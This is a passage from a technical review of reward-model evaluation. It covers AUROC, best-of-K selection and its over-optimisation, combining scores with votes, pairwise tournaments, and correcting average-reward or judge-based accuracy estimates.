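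Reward models trained on attempts by more language models were better at separating correct from incorrect attempts by a language model not included in training. The average AUROC was 0.795 after training on one other model's attempts and 0.835 after training on two, which corresponds to a fall in overlap from about 56% to 49%. It was about 0.86 when the training data included the tested model's own attempts. The variety of models may not explain the whole gain, because adding a second model's attempts would also have added new tasks. Gill and colleagues attribute the gain entirely to variety because the attempts all came from the same set of tasks, but they kept a task for a given model only if it had at least eight successes and eight failures. This left 36 training tasks for GPT-5-mini on one benchmark and 93 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

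More varied training didn't help with an unfamiliar benchmark. The benchmarks covered customer service (Tau2-Bench), calls to software functions (BFCLv3) and medical diagnosis (AgentClinic). The table gives AUROC on held-out tasks from each:

| Training data | Tau2-Bench | BFCLv3 | AgentClinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested benchmark only | 0.923 | 0.879 | 0.793 |
| The other two benchmarks | 0.816 | 0.763 | 0.623 |
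| All three benchmarks | 0.908 | 0.870 | 0.789 |
| None (random weights) | 0.829 | 0.807 | 0.678 |

Some of the overlap on AgentClinic would remain with any design. When Gill and colleagues had the agents repeat only their final diagnosis, the same patient interview often led to a correct diagnosis on one attempt and an incorrect one on another. Precog-RM sees the interview but not the diagnosis, so even if it judged the evidence perfectly, its AUROC would be only 0.89 to 0.95 for the three models tested.

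In the row for random weights, Precog-RM itself is untrained, so the separation comes from the fixed text encoder and the labelled examples. Training on the tested benchmark raised that AUROC by 0.07 to 0.12, and training on the other two benchmarks lowered it by 0.01 to 0.06. The design was the same in both cases, so training helped only when it used data from the tested benchmark.

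## Does picking the highest-scoring answer still work when the scores overlap?

Picking the highest-scoring answer often works even when the scores of correct and incorrect answers overlap heavily, because the reward model only has to rank answers to the same question better than chance. With two samples, any AUROC above 0.5 within the question helps. With dozens or hundreds, the result depends on which answers get the highest scores, and accuracy can fall as the number of samples grows. On one mathematics benchmark, picking the best of 128 answers by score did worse than majority vote in five of six tests, while a method that combined scores with votes did better than majority vote in all six.

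### Choosing between two answers

Suppose that a language model answers a question correctly with probability p, and a developer samples two answers and keeps the one with the higher score. Both are correct with probability p², and then the pick is correct whatever the scores. Exactly one is correct with probability 2p(1−p), and then the pick is correct as often as a correct answer outscores an incorrect one, which is the within-question AUROC. So

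P(correct pick) = p² + 2p(1−p) · AUROC.

With p = 0.3, the formula gives 0.34 at an AUROC of 0.60, 0.42 at 0.79 and 0.51 with a perfect judge. Subtracting p gives the gain, p(1−p)(2·AUROC − 1), which is positive whenever the AUROC is above 0.5. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.79 means the scores overlap by 57%, but the gain is still more than half of what a perfect judge would achieve.

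Majority vote gains nothing from a second sample, because two different answers tie. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports that using a trained verifier to choose between two samples gave an accuracy of about 61% on easy and medium geometry problems and 41% on hard ones, both more than eight points above majority vote.

The formula applies to one question at a time, so using averages across questions can overstate the gain. Suppose p is 0.6 on half of the questions and zero on the rest. The average is still 0.3, but at an AUROC of 0.79 the gain is 7 points, not 12, because a reward model can't pick a correct answer when there are none. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found this kind of variation on MATH. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved the average problem 27% of the time. If all problems were equally hard, ten tries would include a correct answer 96%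 of the time, but the measured success rates imply only 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A pooled AUROC can also overstate the gain. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, Iyengar measured an AUROC of 0.79 when pooling tasks but 0.75 within them.

### Why the highest scores matter more as K grows

Iyengar also gives an exact formula for any K, assuming independent samples and no ties:

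P(correct pick) = K · p · E[H(Y)^(K−1)],

where Y is the score of a random correct answer, H(Y) is the share of all answers that score below it, and E is the average over correct answers. Each of the K samples has a chance p of being correct, and it wins only if the other K−1 all score lower. With K = 2 this reduces to the formula above. As K grows, the power K−1 wipes out the contribution of every answer except those near the top of the score range. Accuracy then approaches the share of correct answers among the very highest scorers, however well or badly the reward model ranks the others.

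Suppose 2% of samples are wrong answers that score higher than all the others. Picking the highest-scoring of K samples then selects one of these wrong answers with probability 1 − 0.98^K, which is 48% at K = 32 and 87% at K = 100. The table compares this case with two others. In all three, the language model is correct 30% of the time.

| How the reward model scores answers | AUROC | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 8 | K = 32 | K = 100 |
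|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bell curves with equal spread | 0.79 | 30% | 42% | 66% | 81% | 89% |
| Perfectly, except that 2% of samples are wrong answers with top scores | 0.97 | 30% | 50% | 81% | 52% | 13% |
| At random, except that 2% of samples are correct answers with top scores | 0.53 | 30% | 31% | 39% | 63% | 91% |

The reward model with the highest AUROC is the best of the three up to K = 8 but by far the worst at K = 100. The model with an AUROC of 0.53 looks nearly useless for comparing pairs of answers, but at K = 100 it does slightly better than the model with bell-curve scores.

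In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that the accuracy of best-of-K selection on a question depends on the shape of the ROC curve. AUROC is the area under the whole curve, whereas accuracy at large K depends on the part near the origin, where only the highest scores pass the cutoff. They conclude that results at small K generally can't predict results at large K. They also show that rejection sampling, which draws answers until one passes a score cutoff, is more accurate than best-of-K for the same amount of computation, though both approach the same accuracy as computation grows without limit.

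### Measured best-of-K curves

The fall in accuracy at large K is called over-optimisation, and it appears with real reward models. In 2024, Frick and colleagues drew random sets of K answers from the 32 that PPE has for each question, took the highest-scoring answer in each set and recorded how often it was correct. They repeated this for every K from 1 to 32. The table gives results for answers by Claude 3 Haiku, averaged over the five tests:

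| Scorer | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at K = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 0.633 | 0.605 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 0.620 | 0.592 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 0.565 | 0.485 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.565 | 0.462 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 0.561 | 0.491 |
| Length alone | 0.467 | 0.355 |

All 13 reward models ended below their peak on answers from all four language models. Some of this drop is chance, because noise tends to inflate the highest point on a curve. With about 640 questions, the figure at K = 32 has a standard error of two points, so Athene-RM-70B's drop of 2.8 points may mean little, but InternLM2-7B-Reward's drop of 10.3 points is real.

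InternLM2-7B-Reward's average AUROC on these answers was 0.57, better than guessing. Its picks still got worse, partly because it did badly on the programming tasks in MBPP-Plus. Its AUROC there was 0.46 across all four language models, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so selecting by its scores does harm on those tasks from K = 2 onwards. Many of the other reward models also over-optimised on MBPP-Plus.

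Liu and colleagues warn in their survey that a reward model's accuracy on pairs may not match its performance in best-of-K selection, and they recommend measuring best-of-K performance directly. A developer can do this with a small labelled sample, and should test the K that will be used. Iyengar built a planner that uses such a sample to choose how to divide a budget among language models, samples and checks. On new tasks, the planner came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. But for top-score selection, its forecasts of accuracy at much larger K were no better than those from extending a fitted curve.

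### Distrusting unusual answers

Over-optimisation happens because a high score can come from quality or from a scoring mistake, and picking the highest-scoring answer favours both. One remedy, called pessimism, lowers the scores of answers that the reward model probably can't rate accurately.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's hidden representation of typical answers. On unusual answers its predictions are worse, so they subtract a multiple of the prediction error from the score:

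adjusted score = r(x,y) − λ · prediction error.

They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and scored them with an OpenAssistant reward model. The prediction network learned only from answers to GSM8K training questions, so the other two benchmarks were unfamiliar to it. Each cell gives the peak accuracy and then the accuracy at K = 512:

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
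|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall and raised the peak. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward and picking the most typical answer worked best, so using the reward made the selection worse.

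Some of the benefit probably comes from formatting. The prompt required the final number on a line in a set format, and answers without that line were unusual. In one example, a long wrong answer without it dropped from near the top of 1,000 candidates to 996th. The penalty may be less useful, then, on tasks where wrong answers look ordinary. The penalty also depended on the reward model's own representation. When the network learned to predict a random network's output instead, accuracy on GSM8K at K = 512 never rose above 74.9%.

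Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that best-of-K selection over-optimises when K is large, and propose a form of rejection sampling whose performance provably does not degrade as K grows. Yu and colleagues consider this method too conservative in practice, because it limits all departures from the language model's usual answers, including good ones, and seldom beats best-of-K with a well-chosen K.

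A milder option is to pick a candidate at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this with 75 candidate actions for robot-control models. This method helped only modestly, and no single degree of randomness was best for both safety and task success under every kind of scoring error.

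### Combining scores with votes

Majority vote is the usual alternative to selection by score. It needs no reward model, only final answers that a program can compare, and it works when the correct answer is the most common one. If a wrong answer is more common, more samples won't help. Iyengar reports that majority vote over answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct stopped improving near 43% on MATH, even though up to 98% of the problems had at least one correct sample. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting hurt on 56.6% of the GPQA-Diamond problems for one family of small language models and on 65.7% for another.

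*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines reward scores with voting. The answer that best-of-K selects depends partly on which samples happen to be drawn. On one mathematics question with overlapping scores, best-of-K raised the chance of a correct answer from 30%, but the chance stayed below 80% even at large K. A correct answer that is selected only 60% of the time is still the most frequent selection, so a vote among the selected answers would nearly always choose it. The method draws many small subsets from the samples already collected, takes the highest-scoring answer in each, and returns the final answer selected most often. It needs no further samples or scores.

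The table shows accuracy when Qwen2.5-3B generates 128 samples per question and GRM, a three-billion-parameter reward model, scores them. The weighted vote adds up the scores of all samples that reach the same final answer.

| Benchmark | Majority vote | Highest score | Weighted vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 66.4% | 64.0% | 67.5% | 70.0% |
| MMLU-Pro mathematics | 65.6% | 66.1% | 64.4% | 69.3% |
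| MMLU-Pro chemistry | 52.5% | 49.0% | 53.1% | 56.5% |
| GSM8K | 80.4% | 81.0% | 81.3% | 82.9% |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.2% | 77.7% | 54.9% | 77.4% |

Selecting by score alone beat majority vote by at most 1.5 points here and lost by up to 3.5. Majority of the Bests beat majority vote by 1.2 to 4.0 points. On MATH-500, Rakhsha and colleagues tested all six pairings of three language models with two reward models. Majority of the Bests beat majority vote by 2.1 to 4.6 points, while selecting by score alone ranged from 9.1 points below majority vote to 2.1 above. These gains are modest for 128 samples per question, but they show that reward scores can improve a majority vote even when selecting by score alone doesn't reliably beat it.

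The weighted vote's collapse on CommonsenseQA may come from the question offset. Suppose three samples give answer A and score 1 each, while one sample gives answer B and scores 2. A wins by 3 to 2. Subtracting 2 from every score keeps the ranking of the samples the same, but B now wins by 0 to −3. The result of a weighted vote therefore depends on a constant that preference training leaves undetermined. Picking the top score, or voting among top scorers, avoids this problem. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) also proves that weighted voting can remain suboptimal in the worst case even with exact rewards, however many samples a developer draws.

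### Comparing answers in pairs

Another way to select an answer is to have a judge compare two at a time. With an ordinary reward model, this selects the same answer as before, because the answer with the highest score wins every comparison. Comparing pairs can help only if the judge reads both answers together and notices where they disagree.

A knockout tournament among K answers needs K−1 comparisons, so 31 for 32 answers. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) ran this kind of tournament on MATH, with a judge that reasons in writing before each verdict, and accuracy rose with each round. But one wrong verdict can eliminate a good answer. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which the best answer wins each match with the same probability, independently of earlier rounds. If that probability is 90%, the best answer wins all five rounds of a 32-answer tournament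 only 59% of the time. This estimate is too pessimistic when several answers are correct, since any of them will do. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) also found that early elimination of strong candidates was rarely a concern in practice.

Comparing every pair avoids early elimination but takes 496 comparisons for 32 answers. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that if the judge is right about every pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the answer with the most wins is correct. With B incorrect answers, each correct answer wins at least B times, while an incorrect one wins at most B−1 times because it can beat only other incorrect answers. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) compares each answer with only four random others and fits a Bradley–Terry model to the results.

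Pairwise comparison isn't always worth the extra computation. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compared both kinds of tournament with ProofGrader, which scores each written proof separately. The tournaments selected proofs that were clearly better than the average candidate, but ProofGrader selected better ones at every number of candidates tested. Comparing every pair also took far more computation than grading each proof once.

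### Selecting answers to train on

Developers also use best-of-K selection to produce training data, and Frick and colleagues tested how well reward models do this. They sampled 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each of nine reward models, they paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, labeled as preferred, with a randomly chosen one, labeled as rejected. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of the language model on each reward model's pairs. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained models.

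The copy trained with Athene-RM-70B had the highest rating, 1216 against 1178 for the original model, so people would prefer it to the original about 55% of the time. Four of the nine reward models, including Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, produced copies rated slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. InternLM2-7B-Reward came third despite its steep fall on Claude 3 Haiku's answers.

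A reward model's pairwise accuracy on human preferences predicted these ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. Among the correctness measures, AUROC and pairwise accuracy were better predictors than the peak or the end of the best-of-K curve, and mathematics was the most informative subject. Frick and colleagues suggest that the curves were less predictive because DPO trains on a fixed set of answers. Over-optimisation could matter more in reinforcement learning, which keeps generating new answers to raise the score. A reward model's performance in its weakest categories also predicted the ratings better than its average performance did, perhaps because training exploits any weak spot.

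With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers compared many measures before finding the best one. Frick and colleagues deliberately chose reward models that did well on RewardBench, so the negative correlation between the ratings and RewardBench scores applies to differences among high-scoring models. It doesn't show that a reward model near the bottom of RewardBench would have trained a better chatbot than one near the top.

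## Can average reward measure how well a language model generalises?

Average reward can sometimes show which of two language models does better on the same unfamiliar questions. It can't reliably show how far one model's accuracy falls between a familiar benchmark and an unfamiliar one, because a model can get half as many answers right on the second benchmark and still have a higher average reward there. A sample of graded answers from the new task can be used to correct the average. But unless the reward scores separate right from wrong answers very well, the share of correct answers in that sample estimates accuracy more precisely than the corrected average does.

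### Two ways to measure a drop in performance

Using average reward to measure generalisation makes sense for tasks without an answer key. Suppose a model has learned to summarise forum posts, and a researcher wants to know whether it can also summarise legal contracts. Paying people to read thousands of contracts is expensive, but a reward model can score the summaries cheaply. The researcher averages the scores on each task and takes the difference between the two averages as the generalisation gap.

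Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, used average reward in some experiments and a different measure in others. They compared three ways of adapting a language model: training it to imitate reference answers, reinforcement learning against a reward model, and best-of-K selection. In one of the main experiments, they trained models to summarise Reddit posts and then tested them on news articles. GPT-4 compared each summary with a human-written one and picked the better, which gave each method a win rate. The researchers used GPT-4 because human preferences are expensive to collect and often noisy.

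They used average reward in a second set of experiments, with an older family of language models in five sizes. They divided the Reddit posts by length, sentiment or forum, trained on one part and tested on the other. A separate reward model, trained on the undivided data, scored the summaries. By this measure, best-of-K selection generalised best, followed by reinforcement learning and then imitation. In the news experiment, win rate dropped by about the same amount for all three. The two experiments also differed in their language models and kinds of shift, so the choice of measure may not explain why the results differ.

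A win rate avoids question offsets, because GPT-4 always compares two summaries of the same text. However, it depends on how good the human-written summaries are, which can vary between benchmarks, and on GPT-4's own errors. Kirk and colleagues checked for such errors by asking people to judge 25 texts from each test set:

| Test set | Training method | Win rate by GPT-4 | Win rate by people |
|---|---|---|---|
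| Reddit posts | Reinforcement learning | 40% | 48% |
| Reddit posts | Imitation | 40% | 40% |
| News articles | Reinforcement learning | 24% | 30% |
| News articles | Imitation | 8% | 30% |

On news articles, imitation lost 32 points and reinforcement learning lost 16 when GPT-4 was the judge, but they lost 10 and 18 when people were. So reinforcement learning generalised better according to GPT-4, and imitation did according to people. This is weak evidence against GPT-4, since 8% of 25 is only two wins, and on a larger set of existing preference labels GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But the disagreement does show that a judge can be acceptable on average and still give a misleading generalisation gap.

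### How average reward can rise while accuracy falls

Write a for a model's accuracy on a benchmark, m₁ for the average score of its correct answers and m₀ for the average score of its incorrect ones. Then

average reward = m₀ + a(m₁ − m₀).

Suppose a reward model gives correct answers an average score of 2 and incorrect ones 1 on benchmark A, and 3 and 2 on benchmark B. A language model that is 60% accurate on A has an average reward of 1 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.6. If it is only 30% accurate on B, its average reward there is 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 2.3, which is 0.7 higher than on A even though its accuracy is half as high.

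The extra point that every answer gets on B is benchmark bias, a difference in average score between two benchmarks that is not caused by a difference in correctness. This bias can come from question offsets or from features of the answers, such as length, that change with the task.

Replacing the average with a score cutoff doesn't solve the problem. Let the scores within each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that the AUROC is 0.92 on each benchmark separately. The table shows what share of each group scores above three possible cutoffs:

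| Cutoff | Correct, A | Incorrect, A | Correct, B | Incorrect, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 84% | 16% | 99.9% | 84% |
| 2.0 | 50% | 2% | 98% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 16% | 0.1% | 84% | 16% |

The best cutoff for A accepts most of the wrong answers on B, and the best cutoff for B rejects most of the right answers on A. A researcher who counted every score above 1.5 as correct would estimate the model's accuracy at 57% on A and 89% on B. If the two benchmarks contribute the same number of answers, the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

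The formula can be turned round to give accuracy:

a = (average reward − m₀) / (m₁ − m₀).

But this requires m₀ and m₁ for the new benchmark, and nobody can measure those without knowing which answers are correct. The gap between them matters as much as their level. If correct answers on B averaged 2.2 instead of 3, raising accuracy from 0% to 100% would raise average reward by only 0.2, so two models with nearly equal average rewards might differ greatly in accuracy.

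### How large is the bias on real questions?

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski provide the best measurements, though they used human ratings instead of answer keys. All 17 of their reward models gave lower average scores to answers to longer questions, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations, although human ratings hardly differed. Under the bell-curve assumption, for a reward model with a pooled AUROC of 0.79, a shift of 0.39 would look like a change of about 39 percentage points in accuracy, and a shift of 0.02 would look like a change of two points. Dividing the questions by topic instead of length moved the average by less than 0.15 standard deviations.

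In the reward experiments by Kirk and colleagues, the average reward of models trained by imitation hardly fell when the sentiment or the forum changed, but it did fall when the models trained on posts under 245 words and summarised longer ones. Longer posts may be harder to summarise, but the evaluating reward model may also have scored any summary of a long post lower. Scoring the human-written summaries of short and long posts with the same reward model would be one way to check. If their average reward was also lower for long posts, by a similar amount, the reward model's bias would be the more likely explanation.

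Modrzejewski and Radzikowski nearly isolated the question's influence by scoring the same empty reply to every question: "Thank you for your question. I will do my best to help." For each of seven reward models, they correlated this reply's score with the average score of the real answers to the same question. The correlation ranged from −0.30 to 0.40, so for some reward models, the average score on a question is partly predictable without reading any real answer. The reply's score isn't a pure measure of the offset, since a polite sentence suits some requests better than others. Subtracting it also wouldn't reliably correct for the offset, because the correlation is negative for one model and near zero for another.

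They also tested whether questions with higher average scores had higher average human ratings. To avoid comparing scores and ratings of the same answers, they averaged the scores over one half of each question's answers and the ratings over the other half. On HelpSteer, these averages had a correlation of 0.22 to 0.31. Human ratings of the two halves had a correlation of 0.38 with each other, so the reward models did fairly well. On a set of Reddit posts, with votes in place of ratings, the reward models' correlation was only 0.00 to 0.09, compared with 0.54 between votes on the two halves. Votes also depend on how many people saw a post, which a reward model can't measure, but average reward was still almost uninformative about these posts.

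Applying a cutoff from HelpSteer to HelpSteer2 gave a milder result than the invented benchmarks did. Answers rated below 2 out of 4 made up at most 3.1% of accepted answers on HelpSteer and at most 8.5% on HelpSteer2. The average rating of accepted answers stayed between roughly 3.2 and 3.4 on both datasets. However, the datasets are closely related, and most of the six reward models had trained on one or both.

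Neither study compares average reward with accuracy across several benchmarks that have answer keys. That comparison would be the most direct test of the proposal and easy to run on data such as PPE, where a program has already marked every answer.

### Which comparisons can average reward support?

Benchmark bias affects a comparison of one model on two benchmarks, but other comparisons have different weaknesses:

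| Comparison | What cancels | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| One model on two benchmarks | Little | Benchmark bias |
| Two models on the same questions | Question offsets | Differences in style and length |
| One model before and after training on the reward, same questions | Question offsets | Over-optimisation |

Question offsets cancel between two models only if both answer the same questions. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski ranked five small language models by average reward on 356 questions, then randomly assigned each model one of four subsets of those questions and ranked the models again. Over 20 repetitions, the second ranking differed from the first between 0 and 12 times, depending on the reward model.

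Averaging doesn't cancel differences in writing style between models. For one reward model that Fein and colleagues tested, padding the correct solutions lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 56.2%. Under the bell-curve assumption, the padding removed about 82% of the gap between correct and incorrect scores. A model that padded all its correct answers and was right 80% of the time would then have the same average reward as a concise model that was right 14% of the time. Real models seldom differ so much in length, but even a small effect of style on the scores could outweigh a lead in accuracy. At an AUROC of 0.79, a five-point lead raises average reward by only 0.06 standard deviations of score.

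Benchmark bias is less of a problem when researchers compare how much two training methods lose on unfamiliar questions, as they often do. Suppose that average reward falls from 1.6 to 0.9 with imitation and from 2.0 to 1.5 with reinforcement learning, and that 0.3 points of each fall come from the questions. The true falls are 0.4 and 0.2, not 0.7 and 0.5, but the difference between them is 0.2 either way. Kirk and colleagues made this kind of comparison with average reward, so their ranking of the three methods is more credible than the size of any single gap. But the bias cancels only if it is the same for both methods, and it won't be if reinforcement learning produces a style that the reward model favours more on one benchmark than on the other.

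Comparing a model's average reward before and after training is also risky if the training used the same reward. Training can raise the scores of incorrect answers without making any of them correct. Suppose training raises the average score of incorrect answers from 0.38 to 0.48, while the average for correct answers stays at 0.95. If the model is right half the time both before and after training, its average reward rises from 0.665 to 0.715. Converting the new average to accuracy with the old values of m₀ and m₁ (0.38 and 0.95) would give 59%, which is nine points too high.

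Using a different scorer for evaluation reduces this risk. Balashankar and colleagues trained language models on one reward and measured win rates with a separate judge. Kirk and colleagues evaluated with a reward model that had a different random seed and a broader training set than the reward models in their experiments, but it was trained on much of the same preference data. It may have shared some of those models' mistakes, which would favour the two methods that rely on a reward model.

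### Checking the scores on the new task

Any of these comparisons is more credible if someone has graded a random sample of answers from the new task, because results on similar questions may not carry over. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), GPT-4o paraphrased some of the questions used to test reward models. The more questions it paraphrased, the less closely a reward model's accuracy on the test matched the results of reinforcement learning with that reward model. Gehrmann makes the related point that the wide range of tasks on which people use reward models complicates validating them in general.

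Researchers can use the graded sample to calculate pairwise accuracy within questions, and should report it next to the average reward. If pairwise accuracy is close to 50%, a difference in average reward between two models on the same questions probably reflects style more than correctness.

A simple check for style bias is to compare the two models' average scores on only the sampled questions that both answered correctly. Neither model has an advantage in correctness on these questions, so a clear difference in scores must come from something else, such as length, formatting or a better explanation. The same comparison is also useful on questions that both got wrong, although some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others. Comparing scores among answers of similar length would show how much of the difference length explains.

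### Correcting for measured errors

Developers can also use graded answers to turn scores into an estimate of accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction for language models that judge answers as correct or incorrect. It uses a formula from 1978 that statisticians also apply to medical screening tests. To apply it to a reward model, a developer first chooses a cutoff and counts every score above it as "correct".

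Let q₁ be the share of correct answers that score above the cutoff and q₀ the share of incorrect answers that score below it. Statisticians call these sensitivity and specificity. If the true accuracy is a, the share of all answers above the cutoff is

p = a·q₁ + (1 − a)(1 − q₀).

Solving for a gives the corrected estimate:

a = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the example of a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. The share of answers this judge accepts is higher than the true accuracy when that accuracy is below 75%, and lower when it is above 75%. A model with no correct answers would appear to be 30% accurate.

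For a reward model with an AUROC of 0.79 whose scores follow bell curves, a cutoff halfway between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers gives a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.716 each. If the language model is 30% accurate, about 41.4% of its answers score above the cutoff. The correction gives (0.414 + 0.716 − 1) / (0.716 + 0.716 − 1) = 0.130 / 0.432 = 0.30, which matches the true accuracy.

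In practice, p, q₀ and q₁ are all estimates. With n ungraded answers, and m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect answers in the graded sample (counts here, not average scores), the approximate standard error is

√[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − a)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + a²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The problem is the denominator, which is 1 for a perfect judge and falls to 0 as AUROC falls to 0.5. The smaller it is, the more it magnifies any error in the numerator. The table applies the formula to 1,000 ungraded answers and a random sample of 200 graded ones, 60 of them correct. True accuracy is 30% in every case.

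| AUROC | Sensitivity and specificity | Share above the cutoff | 95% margin of the corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 84% | 36% | ±9 points |
| 0.79 | 72% | 41% | ±16 points |
| 0.70 | 64% | 44% | ±25 points |
| 0.60 | 57% | 47% | ±53 points |
| 0.55 | 54% | 49% | ±107 points |

At an AUROC of 0.60, which is what the best reward model in PPE achieved on graduate-level science, the corrected estimate is useless. Scoring more answers hardly helps, because most of the uncertainty is in q₀ and q₁. At 0.79, even an unlimited number of ungraded answers would reduce the margin only from 16 points to about 14.5. (The AUROC that matters here is the pooled one, since a single cutoff applies to all questions.)

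The error rates must also hold on the benchmark being evaluated. In the earlier example, with a cutoff of 1.5, sensitivity and specificity are both 84% on benchmark A, and 89% of the answers on B score above the cutoff. Using A's error rates for B gives an estimated accuracy of 107%, which a researcher would cap at 100%, but the true accuracy is 30%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that their estimate stays unbiased under some differences between the graded sample and the test set, including a different proportion of correct answers. But the formula requires the error rates to be the same in both, and benchmark bias changes them.

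The scorer's error rates can also differ between language models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to justify using one model's error rates for another, and warns that when two models are nearly tied, a small remaining bias can produce a false claim about which is better. Suppose two models are each 50% accurate, and the scorer has a sensitivity of 72% for both. Its specificity is 72% for the first model but 65% for the second, whose mistakes are more convincing. Using the first model's error rates for both gives accuracy estimates of 50% and 58%. Differences like this are plausible, since Frick and colleagues found that the same reward model separated some language models' answers noticeably better than others'.

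### When grading alone is better

The 200 graded answers provide an estimate of accuracy without any reward scores. If 60 of them are correct, the estimate is 30% with a margin of about 6 points, which is smaller than every margin in the table. Under the same assumptions, the correction is more precise than grading alone only when the AUROC is above about 0.94, even with unlimited ungraded answers. Correcting the average reward directly, with the formula for a in terms of m₀ and m₁, requires almost the same AUROC. No reward model in PPE comes near that AUROC on any of the five tests.

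Reward scores can still help if researchers use them to adjust the graded result instead of replacing it. Suppose the average reward score for all the answers is 0.1 standard deviations higher than for the 200 graded ones. The graded sample is then probably a little worse than the rest, so researchers should raise the estimate. At an AUROC of 0.79, the best adjustment is about two percentage points. Prediction-powered inference, a general method that Lee, Zeng and colleagues discuss as an alternative to their correction, uses this idea. They note that it can have lower variance than their correction but becomes biased if the graded answers aren't representative.

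The gain from this adjustment also depends on AUROC. With unlimited ungraded answers and a true accuracy of 30%, adding the scores to 200 graded answers gives about the same precision as grading 366 answers at an AUROC of 0.92, 255 at 0.79 and 205 at 0.60. The scores would save a developer a good deal of grading at an AUROC of 0.92, but at 0.60 the developer could get the same precision by grading about five more answers.
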